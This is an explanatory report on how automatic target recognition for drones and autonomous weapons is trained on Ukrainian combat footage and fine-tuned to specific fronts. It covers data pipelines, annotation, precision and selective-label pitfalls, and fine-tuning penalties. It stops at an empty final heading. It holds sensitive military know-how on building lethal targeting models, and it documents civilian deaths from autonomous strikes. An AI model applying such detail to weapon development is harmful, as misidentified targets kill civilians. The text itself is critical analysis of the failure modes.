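# Training autonomous weapons on past battles and fine-tuning them to specific conflicts: how it works and how it fails

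## What a learned targeting system does, and the terms needed to judge it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects, classifies and tracks possible targets in sensor data, most often video from a drone's camera. Armed forces have had versions of it for decades, but current systems learn to recognise vehicles, weapons and people from large numbers of example images. The war in Ukraine has become a major source of such images from real combat, and the Ukrainian government lets partner companies use them for training, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Developers then adapt the resulting models to a particular front, sensor or enemy. A system that did well on recordings of one battle may do badly in the next, and judging how likely that is requires a few distinctions and terms from machine learning.

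ATR can help a human operator, for instance by drawing a box around a possible tank on a screen, or it can identify targets for an autonomous weapon. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A missile that steers itself to a point chosen by a person does not meet this definition, even if its guidance is advanced, because it does not select the target.

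### Detecting, classifying and tracking

Kateryna Bondar divides recognition into three steps in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The system first scans an area and detects anything of interest, which in video means marking the part of the frame where an object seems to be. It then classifies the object by assigning it the most likely category, such as a vehicle, a person or a structure. Finally, it tracks the object from frame to frame, updating its position and predicting its next movements.

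Each step can fail separately. If the detector misses an object, the classifier never receives it, and the classifier may label a correctly detected tractor as an armoured carrier. The tracker can also lose a target after locking onto it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes combat footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a drone that loiters over an area before it dives, locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

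Older ATR worked largely by comparing images with templates. Engineers stored a reference for each type of target, such as a tank's outline from several angles or its radar return, and the software computed how closely each patch of the incoming image resembled each reference. If the resemblance exceeded a set threshold, the system reported a match. Such a system is narrow, but engineers can inspect how it works. They can look up which template produced a false match, and can guess that the system will perform poorly at angles for which no template was stored.

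A learned system usually relies on a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic governed by a very large number of adjustable values, rather than on stored outlines. People first carry out annotation, marking what each training image shows. The network produces a prediction for an image, and a training procedure measures how far the prediction is from the annotation, then adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. The predictions improve over many thousands of images. Engineers do not specify features such as a tank's turret; training settles on whatever visual patterns best predict the annotations. This flexibility often lets the network recognise a half-hidden tank at an angle absent from its training images. However, engineers cannot easily tell from the values which patterns the network uses, and CSIS counts this opacity among the reasons full autonomy remains high-risk.

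Popular descriptions tend not to distinguish template matching from trained networks. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that AI in a drone compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand and does not understand a situation as an operator does. His account of comparing images describes template matching better than it describes a trained network, but his point about understanding applies to both.

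Training also fixes the categories a system can assign. CSIS reported that ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, used openly available data to train software that identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. If that list is complete, the software has no category for a civilian on foot, so it can only label a farmer with a spade as infantry or not label him at all.

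### Following a target and choosing one

News reports use "AI drone" for two functions that place very different demands on recognition. The first is lock-on. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained its use in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, an August 2026 summary of a Business Insider report. A person finds the target on the video feed and marks it for the drone's guidance software. The software corrects the drone's course to keep following the marked object, even if jamming cuts the video or the command link. Lock-on depends on tracking and needs little or no classification, because the software can establish that a patch of one frame shows the same thing as a patch of the last without categorizing it.

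The other function is target selection. A person sends the drone to an area, and the software searches the scene, classifies what it finds and picks something to attack. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a Russian attack in July 2026 in which the system apparently made the final choice of target without a person. The article contrasts this with many earlier systems, in which the operator chose the target and AI took over only for the "last mile".

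The best-known figures on what AI adds to drones concern guidance. CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Without it, small drones fail for reasons that have little to do with recognising targets: jammers drown out the control signal, hills block it, the picture reaches the pilot two or three seconds late, and the pilot may lack the skill to hit a moving vehicle. Software that flies the last stretch removes many of these problems. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, which are estimates and do not come from a controlled trial. Highly skilled pilots already reached 30 to 50 percent by hand, so they gain less from the software.

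CSIS describes last-mile navigation as the stage after the operator has confirmed the target, so a strike succeeds when the drone reaches the object the operator picked. If the operator mistook a farm lorry for an army one, hitting it would presumably still count. The success rate therefore doesn't measure recognition, and a drone could score 80 percent with a very poor classifier or no classifier at all.

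### How much autonomy is in use

In 2025 CSIS found that full autonomy had not yet reached the Ukrainian battlefield. AI improved separate functions, and people still decided whether to strike. Even partial autonomy was scarce. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The Institute for the Study of War likewise concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale, but it relayed reports of a Russian drone that detected, classified and selected targets with no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching it 30 to 50 times a day in test configurations.

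An earlier Ukrainian trial became public only in June 2026. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a summary of reporting by New Scientist and Ars Technica, attributes the account to the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. He said that about two years before, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, a team had released ten quadcopters that flew to a set zone and attacked whatever they found there. The drones sent back no video. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyi summed up as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has released footage, and the trial was not repeated because Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision.

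The position had shifted by late 2026, mostly on the Russian side. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian officers, and specialists who examined the wreckage, concluded that operators had directed the drone to that station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the exact target. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of the tanks. On this account, the classifier may have worked as its makers intended, and the three people died because the steering failed.

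The evidence for autonomy in that case is good but not conclusive. The drones carried no antennas for remote control, but as Rzeczpospolita pointed out, a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need one. Investigators found stronger evidence in a computing module, which held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. Bondar said that if the findings hold up, the attack is the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type.

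In December 2026, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that Russia was already striking Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv with AI-equipped drones, and that their target recognition still made a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance may mean only navigation without satellites, so the Kyiv strike does not by itself show that software chose the targets.

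Accounts conflict on how much autonomy Ukraine gives its drones. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who said that the Hornet, a strike drone trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, can identify and track targets by itself once launched towards an area. Zhluktenko told UNIAN that the same drone has lock-on, and that all systems now in the field largely keep a human in the loop. Both accounts may be right if the Hornet can select targets but its crews usually do not let it.

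Some of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. An expert interviewed by UNN thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because an operator must still guide the drone to the right area before it searches for and identifies targets on its own. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that then attacked what it found would already be an autonomous weapon. As of early December 2026, it seems, a person still picks the target in most drone strikes, while Russia also uses some drones that pick their own. Their share is unclear.

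### Counting right and wrong calls

Lee's "significant number of errors" could mean that the drones miss real targets or that they attack the wrong things. Kokhanovskyi reports hits on soldiers and a truck but gives nothing to compare them with. Measuring how well a system recognizes targets requires images whose contents people already know.

Developers divide such images into three groups. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model during development and choose among them, and they hold back the test set until the end to get the final score. They keep the groups separate because a network can nearly memorise its training images, and because developers who keep picking the version with the best validation score end up with one that suits those particular images. The terms are not always used this way. The Ukrainian defence ministry's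 Avengers team, which builds models for analysing drone footage, keeps what CSIS calls a validation dataset. It shares no content with the training data and shows tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The team uses it to benchmark models, so it is closer to a test set as defined here.

Suppose a system has to identify the military trucks in a hypothetical test set of 1,000 trucks, 100 military and 900 civilian.

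| | Called a target | Not called a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Civilian trucks | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the system's target calls that are right: 80 out of 125, or 64 percent. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds: 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly calls targets: 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Accuracy, the share of all trucks that the system gets right, is 93.5 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never called anything a target would score 90 percent.

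The 5 percent and the 64 percent are both calculated from the same 45 mistakes. Precision often matters more for people on the ground. Here, a precision of 64 percent means that more than a third of the trucks this system would attack are civilian. Precision also depends on how many civilian trucks are on the road. If that number doubled and the system stayed the same, false calls would rise to 90 and precision would fall to 47 percent.

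Published figures often leave out what a percentage is a percentage of. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. This could mean that 1.6 percent of its alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6 percent of all passing cars, birds and voices set off an alarm, which would give air-defence crews a constant stream of false alarms. Crews switch on radars mainly in response to Zvook's alerts, which suggests the first meaning but does not confirm it.

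Most classifiers also attach a confidence to each call, a number between 0 and 1. Developers set a threshold, and the system reports a target only when its confidence is above it. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. In the example, a stricter setting might leave 60 correct calls and 12 false ones, which raises precision to 83 percent and cuts recall to 60 percent. The same arithmetic produces both the call and the confidence, and the confidence can be high when the call is wrong. A model has good calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of its calls at 0.9 are correct. An operator watching the screen can take a second look at a doubtful call, but an autonomous weapon has to rely on the threshold its developers chose beforehand.

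All these numbers describe performance on the test set and in conditions like those in it. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, caused for example by a change of season or a change in who drives which vehicles. A test set taken from the same recordings as the training set will not reveal this shift, because both were filmed in the same fields and weather with the same cameras. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as recent footage from the front where the system will operate.

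## How combat footage becomes training data

Before a model can learn from recent footage of a front, someone has to choose the useful parts and label what they show. Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a tree line for twenty minutes. An army truck stands half under the branches, a second truck is so deep in the trees that nobody notices it, and a farmer's van passes on the road. At 30 frames a second, the flight produces 36,000 images. Only a small share will be used to train a model, and the model's later mistakes depend partly on how people chose those images.

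### From a drone's camera to an annotated frame

The video goes to VEZHA, a live-streaming service within the battle-management system DELTA. Ukrainian forces use DELTA to gather reports and plot them on a shared digital map. Several operators can watch the same stream and log what they see, such as a tank's position, a destroyed vehicle or an artillery strike. According to CSIS, these entries appear on the map with screenshots and further details. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026) reports that DELTA also supplies most of the ministry's training data.

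Nobody could annotate all of this video. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a 2026 article based on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders, reports over 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air. Software in VEZHA therefore ranks live feeds by activity, from those showing fighting or large movements of troops and equipment down to those over fairly empty fields. After a flight, the team runs automated analysis only on the most difficult footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video, because the computing is expensive and people can pick out vehicles in clear, low-altitude video. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, described a similar rule for training data, which gives priority to material directly relevant to combat operations.

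These rules suit an army that needs to find Russian equipment quickly, but they favour scenes with recognised targets, so the selected footage poorly represents what a drone will fly over. The twenty-minute flight has a good chance of being selected because a truck is visible. A flight over the same tree line a day earlier, showing only the farmer's van, would probably have gone unused.

The next step is annotation, in which a person typically draws a box around the truck in each chosen frame and gives it a class. The Avengers team started in 2022 with roadside cameras and later moved to drone video. It had too few people to do all the annotation, so volunteers and private companies did part of it. To keep the groups consistent, the team wrote labelling standards that cover factors such as resolution, season and metadata (details stored with a video, such as the recording time and camera).

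Any annotation standard has to specify whether the box around a half-hidden truck should cover the visible half or the estimated whole, and whether a burned-out tank still counts as a tank. *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*, a March 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, includes a picture of four destroyed vehicles in a snowy field, each with a green targeting marker on it. A model that has learned to label wrecks as tanks will detect many of them on an old battlefield, and a drone that relies on it may be wasted on one.

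CSIS calls the result a "universal military data set". By September 2026 it held more than 5 million annotated frames, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), a summary of a ministry statement. In March the ministry had said its frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, so an average flight contributes a few hundred frames at most. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* instead reports over 6 million object detections. Both figures probably describe the same collection, since one frame can show several objects.

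Neither figure is a count of separate vehicles. If annotators mark the half-hidden truck in fifty frames, the dataset gains fifty frames and fifty detections, but they all show the same truck in the same place and light. The model would learn much more from fifty trucks in different places.

### Checking and filtering

To test its models, the Avengers team built the separate validation dataset of recoloured, camouflaged and netted tanks. Keeping test data separate from training data matters because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If a developer shuffled the frames of the truck and put every tenth one in the test set, a model could score well by memorising that truck and tree line. It is sounder to assign whole flights to one set or the other, and better still to separate the sets by place and month. CSIS does not report whether the Avengers team separates its training and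 validation data by frame, flight or location.

CSIS also says the validation set accurately measures false positives. But its examples are all tanks in difficult conditions, which mainly test recall. Measuring false positives requires images of things that are not tanks, such as tractors, sheds, wrecks and inflatable decoys. The Avengers set may well include such images. If it does not, a model that labels every object a tank would score very well on it.

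Labels also let the team filter the dataset. A drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its own product's camera, resolution and flight altitude, which suits the small specialised models that Ukrainian developers prefer. In a 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Ruslan Prylypko of the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka gave the example of a company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones. It needs thousands of examples of Shaheds from different angles, and has no use for footage of tanks or trenches. Developers can filter only by what annotators recorded, so they can't select winter footage unless someone labelled the season.

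### Who may train on the data

By 2025 the Avengers team was letting vetted developers train models on selected parts of the dataset. A government resolution in March 2026 made this a formal programme, which the ministry runs through a platform named Avengers Labs (British documents call it Avengers AI Labs). The ministry's August announcement lists conditions for companies: no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no businesses there, no sanctions against them, and no operations in occupied territory. None of these conditions concerns what a company's model is for, although Cabinet Resolution No. 310 contains a longer list.

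Once a company passes the checks, its developers send their training and validation code to the platform, which runs the code on the data without sending them any footage. Myronenko said that they cannot copy or extract anything. The data reaches the platform anonymised and after a delay, to avoid putting troops at risk. By late September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models there, and soldiers were using three of the resulting products at the front.

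Britain is the first foreign partner. Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an AI agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*). Up to 12 British companies will get access to the training platform after a competition and Ukrainian export-control checks. Officials have called this a world first, but only the foreign access to the platform is new, because Ukraine had shared combat-derived training data with allies before (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

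The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* commits each country to respect the other's sovereignty over its data, but it creates no legal obligations. In practice, Ukraine protects its data by keeping the footage on the platform. Companies can presumably take trained models off the platform, since they put them into products. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026).

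Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, had argued for a similar arrangement. They describe battlefield data as an artificial club good, meaning that one developer's use does not deplete the data, but the holder can keep others out. They argue that defence ministries should manage the club rather than leave it to private companies. They reviewed the policies of NATO and several Western states and found that only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies giving them some control over such data.

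Three other collections often appear in the same news reports as Avengers Labs.

| Collection | Who runs it | Reported size | Contents | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Ukrainian defence ministry | Over 5 million annotated frames | Tanks, artillery, air defence, infantry, drones | Approved Ukrainian companies; up to 12 British ones |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Ukrainian state bodies, with software from the US company Palantir | No total published | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets | Ukrainian developers, after a security check |
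| Enabled Intelligence | US data-labelling company | Over 500,000 hours of video | Labelled aerial objects, vehicles and ground activity | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |
| OCHI | Ukrainian non-profit | 2 million hours by late 2024 | Stored video from over 15,000 drone crews | No public terms |

The Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, concentrates on helping interceptor drones find and destroy Shaheds and other attack drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By June, more than 100 companies were using it, and its images covered different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. An aerial target against the sky is in some ways easier to recognise than a truck among trees, and few civilians fly anything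 that looks like a Shahed. Good results from interceptors trained on this data would therefore be weak evidence of how well models recognise targets on the ground.

Enabled Intelligence sells access to labelled data and has a contract worth up to $708 million with the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the company's drone footage from Ukraine includes every weather condition and every terrain type. He did not disclose where the company got it. Without knowing the source, a buyer cannot easily check the claim about terrain or whether the same flights appear in another dataset the buyer uses for testing.

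OCHI began in 2022 as a way to show commanders the video from all nearby crews on one screen, and the team only later realised that the recordings were worth keeping. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that OCHI had collected 2 million hours of video. The Reuters report, carried by ThePrint as *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, describes Avengers as another system. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026), an article about the ministry's new platform, gives the same number as an estimate of what Ukraine as a whole had gathered. Readers could easily conclude that companies on Avengers Labs train on 2 million hours of video.

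Played at 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would last about 46 hours. OCHI's archive is more than 40,000 times as long, but Dmitriev was counting stored video. A model cannot use that video to learn to tell a tank from a tractor until someone annotates at least part of it. Developers can still use unlabelled video for some kinds of pretraining, in which a model learns general visual patterns such as edges, textures and motion.

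### Images, outcomes and behaviour

Most of what these platforms offer is imagery, which teaches a model what things look like, such as a tank from several angles, an explosion on a thermal camera, or a vehicle under branches. A correctly annotated picture of the army truck shows how such a truck looks from that height on that morning, but not whether it was carrying shells or wounded soldiers. A model trained only on such pictures cannot learn to distinguish the two cases.

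Engagement outcomes are records of what happened after an attack. Macaulay reports that Ukrainian drones made around 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, and that roughly 240,000 of them killed or critically wounded Russian personnel. Dmitriev said that software could learn from such material which trajectories and angles make a weapon most effective. Kot and colleagues note that jamming leaves traces in a drone's flight log, which developers can use to make the next version more resistant. But a success rate can't be calculated from the 820,000 strikes without knowing how many attacks failed. It is also harder to verify whose vehicle a drone hit than to verify that it hit one.

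Patterns of behaviour are records of what people and vehicles do over time. UNITED24 Media describes clips of soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to escape a drone. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* reports that the ministry's AI centre is building a platform called SPECTR to analyse battlefield data and predict the enemy's actions. Software trained on footage of such behaviour can predict where a vehicle is likely to go next, which helps it keep track of a target. Using behaviour to decide who is a target is much riskier, because a civilian driver who sees a drone will swerve too. If nearly all the swerving drivers in the archive are soldiers, because drone crews were attacking soldiers when they filmed, a model may learn to treat swerving as evidence that a driver is a soldier.

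### What never reaches the archive

Drones film where units expect the enemy, and less often in fog, heavy rain or strong wind. The recording usually ends when jamming or a hill cuts the link, so the archive contains less footage from the most heavily jammed places than the number of flights would suggest. These gaps may grow as weapons become more autonomous. The ten quadcopters in the reported trial near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, for instance, sent back no video. If such a weapon attacks the wrong thing and nobody goes to look, no image of the mistake will reach a training set.

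The second truck in the example appears in the footage but has no box around it, which causes a different problem. Standard training treats everything outside the boxes as background. If the model detects the truck, the training procedure counts this as an error and adjusts the model to ignore similar shapes. Annotators miss well-camouflaged vehicles more often than exposed ones, so training makes the model less likely to detect the vehicles that people most need help finding.

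Unnoticed targets also make test scores hard to interpret. The ministry says its detection system finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, but does not explain how it measured this. Nobody has a list of all enemy targets, so the ministry probably compared the system's detections with targets that people saw or confirmed later. If 100 vehicles are in view, people and software together notice 80, and the software finds 56, then it has found 70 percent of the known targets but only 56 percent of all the targets.

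Civilians may be missing simply because annotators had no label for them. The ministry's list of what the Avengers data covers includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, but no civilian class. The list may be incomplete, and Kot and colleagues count data on non-combatants as part of battlefield data in general. But if annotators leave the farmer's van unmarked, developers cannot measure how often a model mistakes vans for military vehicles unless they go back through the footage and label the vans. Even that will not help much if the dataset contains few civilians because selection favoured fighting over quiet roads.

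An annotator may also label a civilian as infantry by mistake. From 200 metres up, a thermal camera shows a man with a spade as a small warm shape with something long in his hands. If the annotator labels him as infantry, the model trains on his image as an example of infantry.

### When only some sightings have outcomes

Outcome records are also incomplete because they cover only the cases that someone chose to act on, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In bail cases, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant would commit a crime on release only if a judge releases him. In a war, people usually examine a vehicle closely if they have attacked it or are about to, so nobody may ever learn what the vehicles they left alone were.

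In a hypothetical month, a recognition system reports 1,000 vehicles as military. Operators look at each report and attack the 300 that seem clearest, for instance those with a visible gun or those inside an enemy position. Crews film the results, and analysts establish that 270 of the 300 were military. The operators leave the other 700 alone, half of which were also military.

| | Sightings | Military | Not military | Share military |
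|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 300 | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Left alone | 700 | 350 | 350 | 50% |
| All sightings | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | 62% |

The developers have only the top row. If they take the recorded hit rate of 90 percent as the system's precision, they overstate it by 28 percentage points. The recorded rate is higher because operators removed most of the system's mistakes before anyone could record them. If the system attacked everything it reported, a developer who trusted the record would expect 100 wrong attacks, but there would be 380.

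The defence ministry lists lock-on and target selection by the drone itself as common uses for models trained on its dataset. The hit rate from attacks chosen by human operators is reasonable evidence about lock-on, as long as operators keep choosing in the same way. It can be badly misleading about target selection, because the drone encounters all 1,000 sightings and no one discards the doubtful ones.

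More strikes of the same kind would not fix the estimate. Without information on the 700 sightings that nobody attacked, the true precision could be anywhere from 27 percent, if none of them were military, to 97 percent, if all were. To get that information, the developers could pick 100 of the 700 at random and send reconnaissance drones to inspect them. If 50 turned out to be military, the estimate for all sightings would be 62 percent, with a margin of roughly 7 points either way. The sample has to be random because crews choosing for themselves would tend to recheck vehicles that already seemed suspicious.

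Footage selection can also make a system look worse than it is. The Avengers team's post-flight analysis concentrates on the footage that people find hardest to read, so a score based only on that footage would understate how well a model does on clear video.

### Wrong labels, and whether more data helps

Annotators sometimes give an object the wrong class, miss it, draw its box badly, or record a strike as a success because smoke hid the result. There is no public figure for how common these errors are in the Ukrainian datasets. Some are inevitable because the targets are often small and blurred, their crews try to hide them, and the people labelling them come from many different groups.

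Random labeling mistakes do limited damage. If annotators occasionally call a truck a tank, a model with enough correct examples can still learn the difference. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the model learns them as though they were correct, and a test set with the same mistakes will not reveal them. Suppose annotators mark 100 trucks in a test set as military, but ten are civilian trucks with green tarpaulins. A model that has learned the same mistake labels all 100 as military and gets a recall of 100 percent. A better model labels only the 90 military trucks that way and gets 90 percent, so a developer who relies on the score will choose the worse model.

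Software can make labelling errors consistent even when the annotators' own errors are not. The Avengers team built models to help analysts annotate, which saves a lot of work because correcting a suggested box is faster than drawing one. But a tired analyst may accept a wrong suggestion, and the next model is then trained on that error. Labels can also go out of date. CEPA notes that Russian crews add cages and improvised armour to their tanks, so a model trained on older images may no longer recognise them. A model trained only on older images would also suggest poor labels for the new ones.

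Most of the developers who discussed the question with Euromaidan Press cared more about the quality of data than the amount. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by Walrus, said that enough properly labelled and cleaned data is harder to get than raw data, and that in his experience good labels matter far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, emphasized volume more. He credited his system's performance to training on millions of videos, though he also mentioned consistent, high-quality training.

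These opinions come from people with products in the field, none of whom published a comparison. They are also partly talking about different problems. More footage helps when a model has seen too few examples of something, such as a rare vehicle or a snowy night. It doesn't fix the labelling error with the green tarpaulins, because annotators who follow the same rule will mislabel the new trucks too. Another National Guard developer, known as Jack, added that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres are different tasks that need separate training and tests. Even a large set of excellent images for one task may be of little use for the other.

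Companies on Avengers Labs have no direct access to the dataset, so their developers cannot check a suspect label in the usual way, by looking at the image. They may see that a model keeps confusing two kinds of truck, but they depend on the ministry to find out whether the model or the annotator was wrong.

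## How a model is fine-tuned to one conflict

Combat footage usually comes late in a model's training. To make software that recognises Russian trucks in a particular drone's footage, most developers take a network that already recognises everyday objects and train it further on combat footage. An untrained network would have to learn everything from that footage, including what a wheel looks like.

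### Three rounds of training

Pretraining, the first and broadest round of training, normally uses civilian pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common starting point, MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images with 2.5 million marked objects of 91 kinds, including cars, people, apples and suitcases. A network learns to recognize edges and textures in such pictures, then parts such as wheels and windows, then whole objects. Much of this carries over to military images, so later rounds need far fewer examples.

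The second round is broad military training. It adds categories that civilian collections lack, such as howitzers and armoured carriers, preferably filmed in many places and seasons with many cameras. The third round fine-tunes the model to one theatre, for instance on recent winter footage of one front, shot with the type of camera the new drone will carry. Companies on Avengers Labs can do both rounds on the ministry's footage.

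Real products follow this sequence only loosely. According to CSIS, the US drone maker Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for military use. The German company Quantum Systems planned to train its recognition software on Ukrainian datasets. Some developers skip the middle round and go straight from civilian pictures to a few hundred images of the vehicles they want the model to recognize.

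The timing of specialist data may matter as well as the amount. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that mixing specialist text into a language model's pretraining brought gains that later training could not replace, even when the later training also repeated older general data. The advantage was largest for subjects that were rare in the pretraining data. Tanks are rare in civilian photo collections, so the same might be true of target recognition, but the experiments used text.

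### What the training procedure minimises

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the adjustable values that training sets. A general form of the quantity that the procedure tries to make small is:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)²

The first term is the average loss on the n new images. Here xᵢ is one image, yᵢ is its annotation, and ℓ is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets further from the annotation. This term pulls the weights towards the values that fit the new footage best. The second term penalizes moving away from the old model. It adds up the squared differences between each weight and its value before fine-tuning, wⱼ⁰, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

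A network with a single weight shows the trade-off between fitting the new data and staying close to the old weights. Suppose the old value is 1, the loss on the new data is (w − 3)², and the penalty for moving away from the old value is λ(w − 1)². Their sum is smallest at w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 3 when λ is 0, 2 when λ is 1, and 1.2 when λ is 9. Many developers leave the penalty out and limit the change in other ways, such as training briefly or freezing some layers.

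Some weights matter more than others to what the model already does. *AHC* (2026), a study of detectors for very small chips, uses elastic weight consolidation, which multiplies each weight's squared distance from its old value by an estimate of that weight's importance to the earlier task. This lets unimportant weights move freely while keeping important ones near their old values.

Both versions of the formula use the penalty as a substitute for measuring how well the model still does on last summer's footage. This relies on networks with similar weights behaving similarly, which they often do, but one of the experiments below suggests that they don't always.

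### Small models for particular cameras and heights

Ukrainian developers mostly fine-tune small models, each for a narrow job, instead of building one large model for everything. One reason is that an expendable drone carries a cheap chip, which has to process video at 30 or more frames a second. A small model is also quicker to retrain when the enemy changes its equipment. The Avengers team told CSIS that, in its experience, several small models, each trained for footage from particular drones or from satellites, were also much more accurate than a single comprehensive one.

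A narrow model can do well because it has less to learn. For example, a truck that is 40 pixels long from 100 metres is about 10 pixels long from 400 metres with the same camera, and covers a sixteenth of the area. At 40 pixels a network can use the shape of the cab, but at 10 it has little more than a blob and its surroundings, so a model that handles both has to learn two rather different tasks. If a drone always searches from about the same height, a model trained only on footage from that height and camera has just one of those tasks to learn.

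In the STORE experiments that Liezenga and colleagues ran, larger models generally beat smaller ones, but all of them had trained on broad civilian data and none specialised in a particular camera or height. A small specialist may well still beat a large generalist on footage from the camera and height it was trained for, and lose to it on other footage. CSIS gives no figures for the Avengers team's comparison, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is.

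Filtering also reduces the variety of the data. Suppose a developer starts with 5 million frames and filters by camera, height and season, and each filter keeps one frame in five. That leaves 40,000 frames. At 300 frames a flight, they come from only about 130 flights, perhaps over a handful of villages. The model may then learn features of those villages as well as of the vehicles.

### How quickly a model can learn a new threat

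Zvook, the Ukrainian microphone network, is one of the few systems with a published update time. Its software first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then identifies the type, such as a helicopter, a cruise missile or a drone with a petrol engine. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on its sound. It then updates all the stations remotely.

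The week covers collecting the data, and CSIS does not report how long training and testing take. The new drone also has to keep flying past microphones that may not recognise it during that week. Zvook's task is probably easier than most. Its stations don't move, so the background noise changes slowly, and a new engine adds one sound to a list that otherwise stays the same. A camera drone that moves to another front may encounter new terrain, light and vehicles all at once.

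The US Navy is paying for faster updates of this harder kind. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports on a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that retrains the mine-detection models on underwater drones. Updating those models to recognise new mines could previously take up to six months, and Domino says it has cut this to days. The company's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in "a week rather than a year". This is a supplier's estimate for a hypothetical move, and it is little evidence of how many mines the retrained model would find.

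### Whether civilian data is enough

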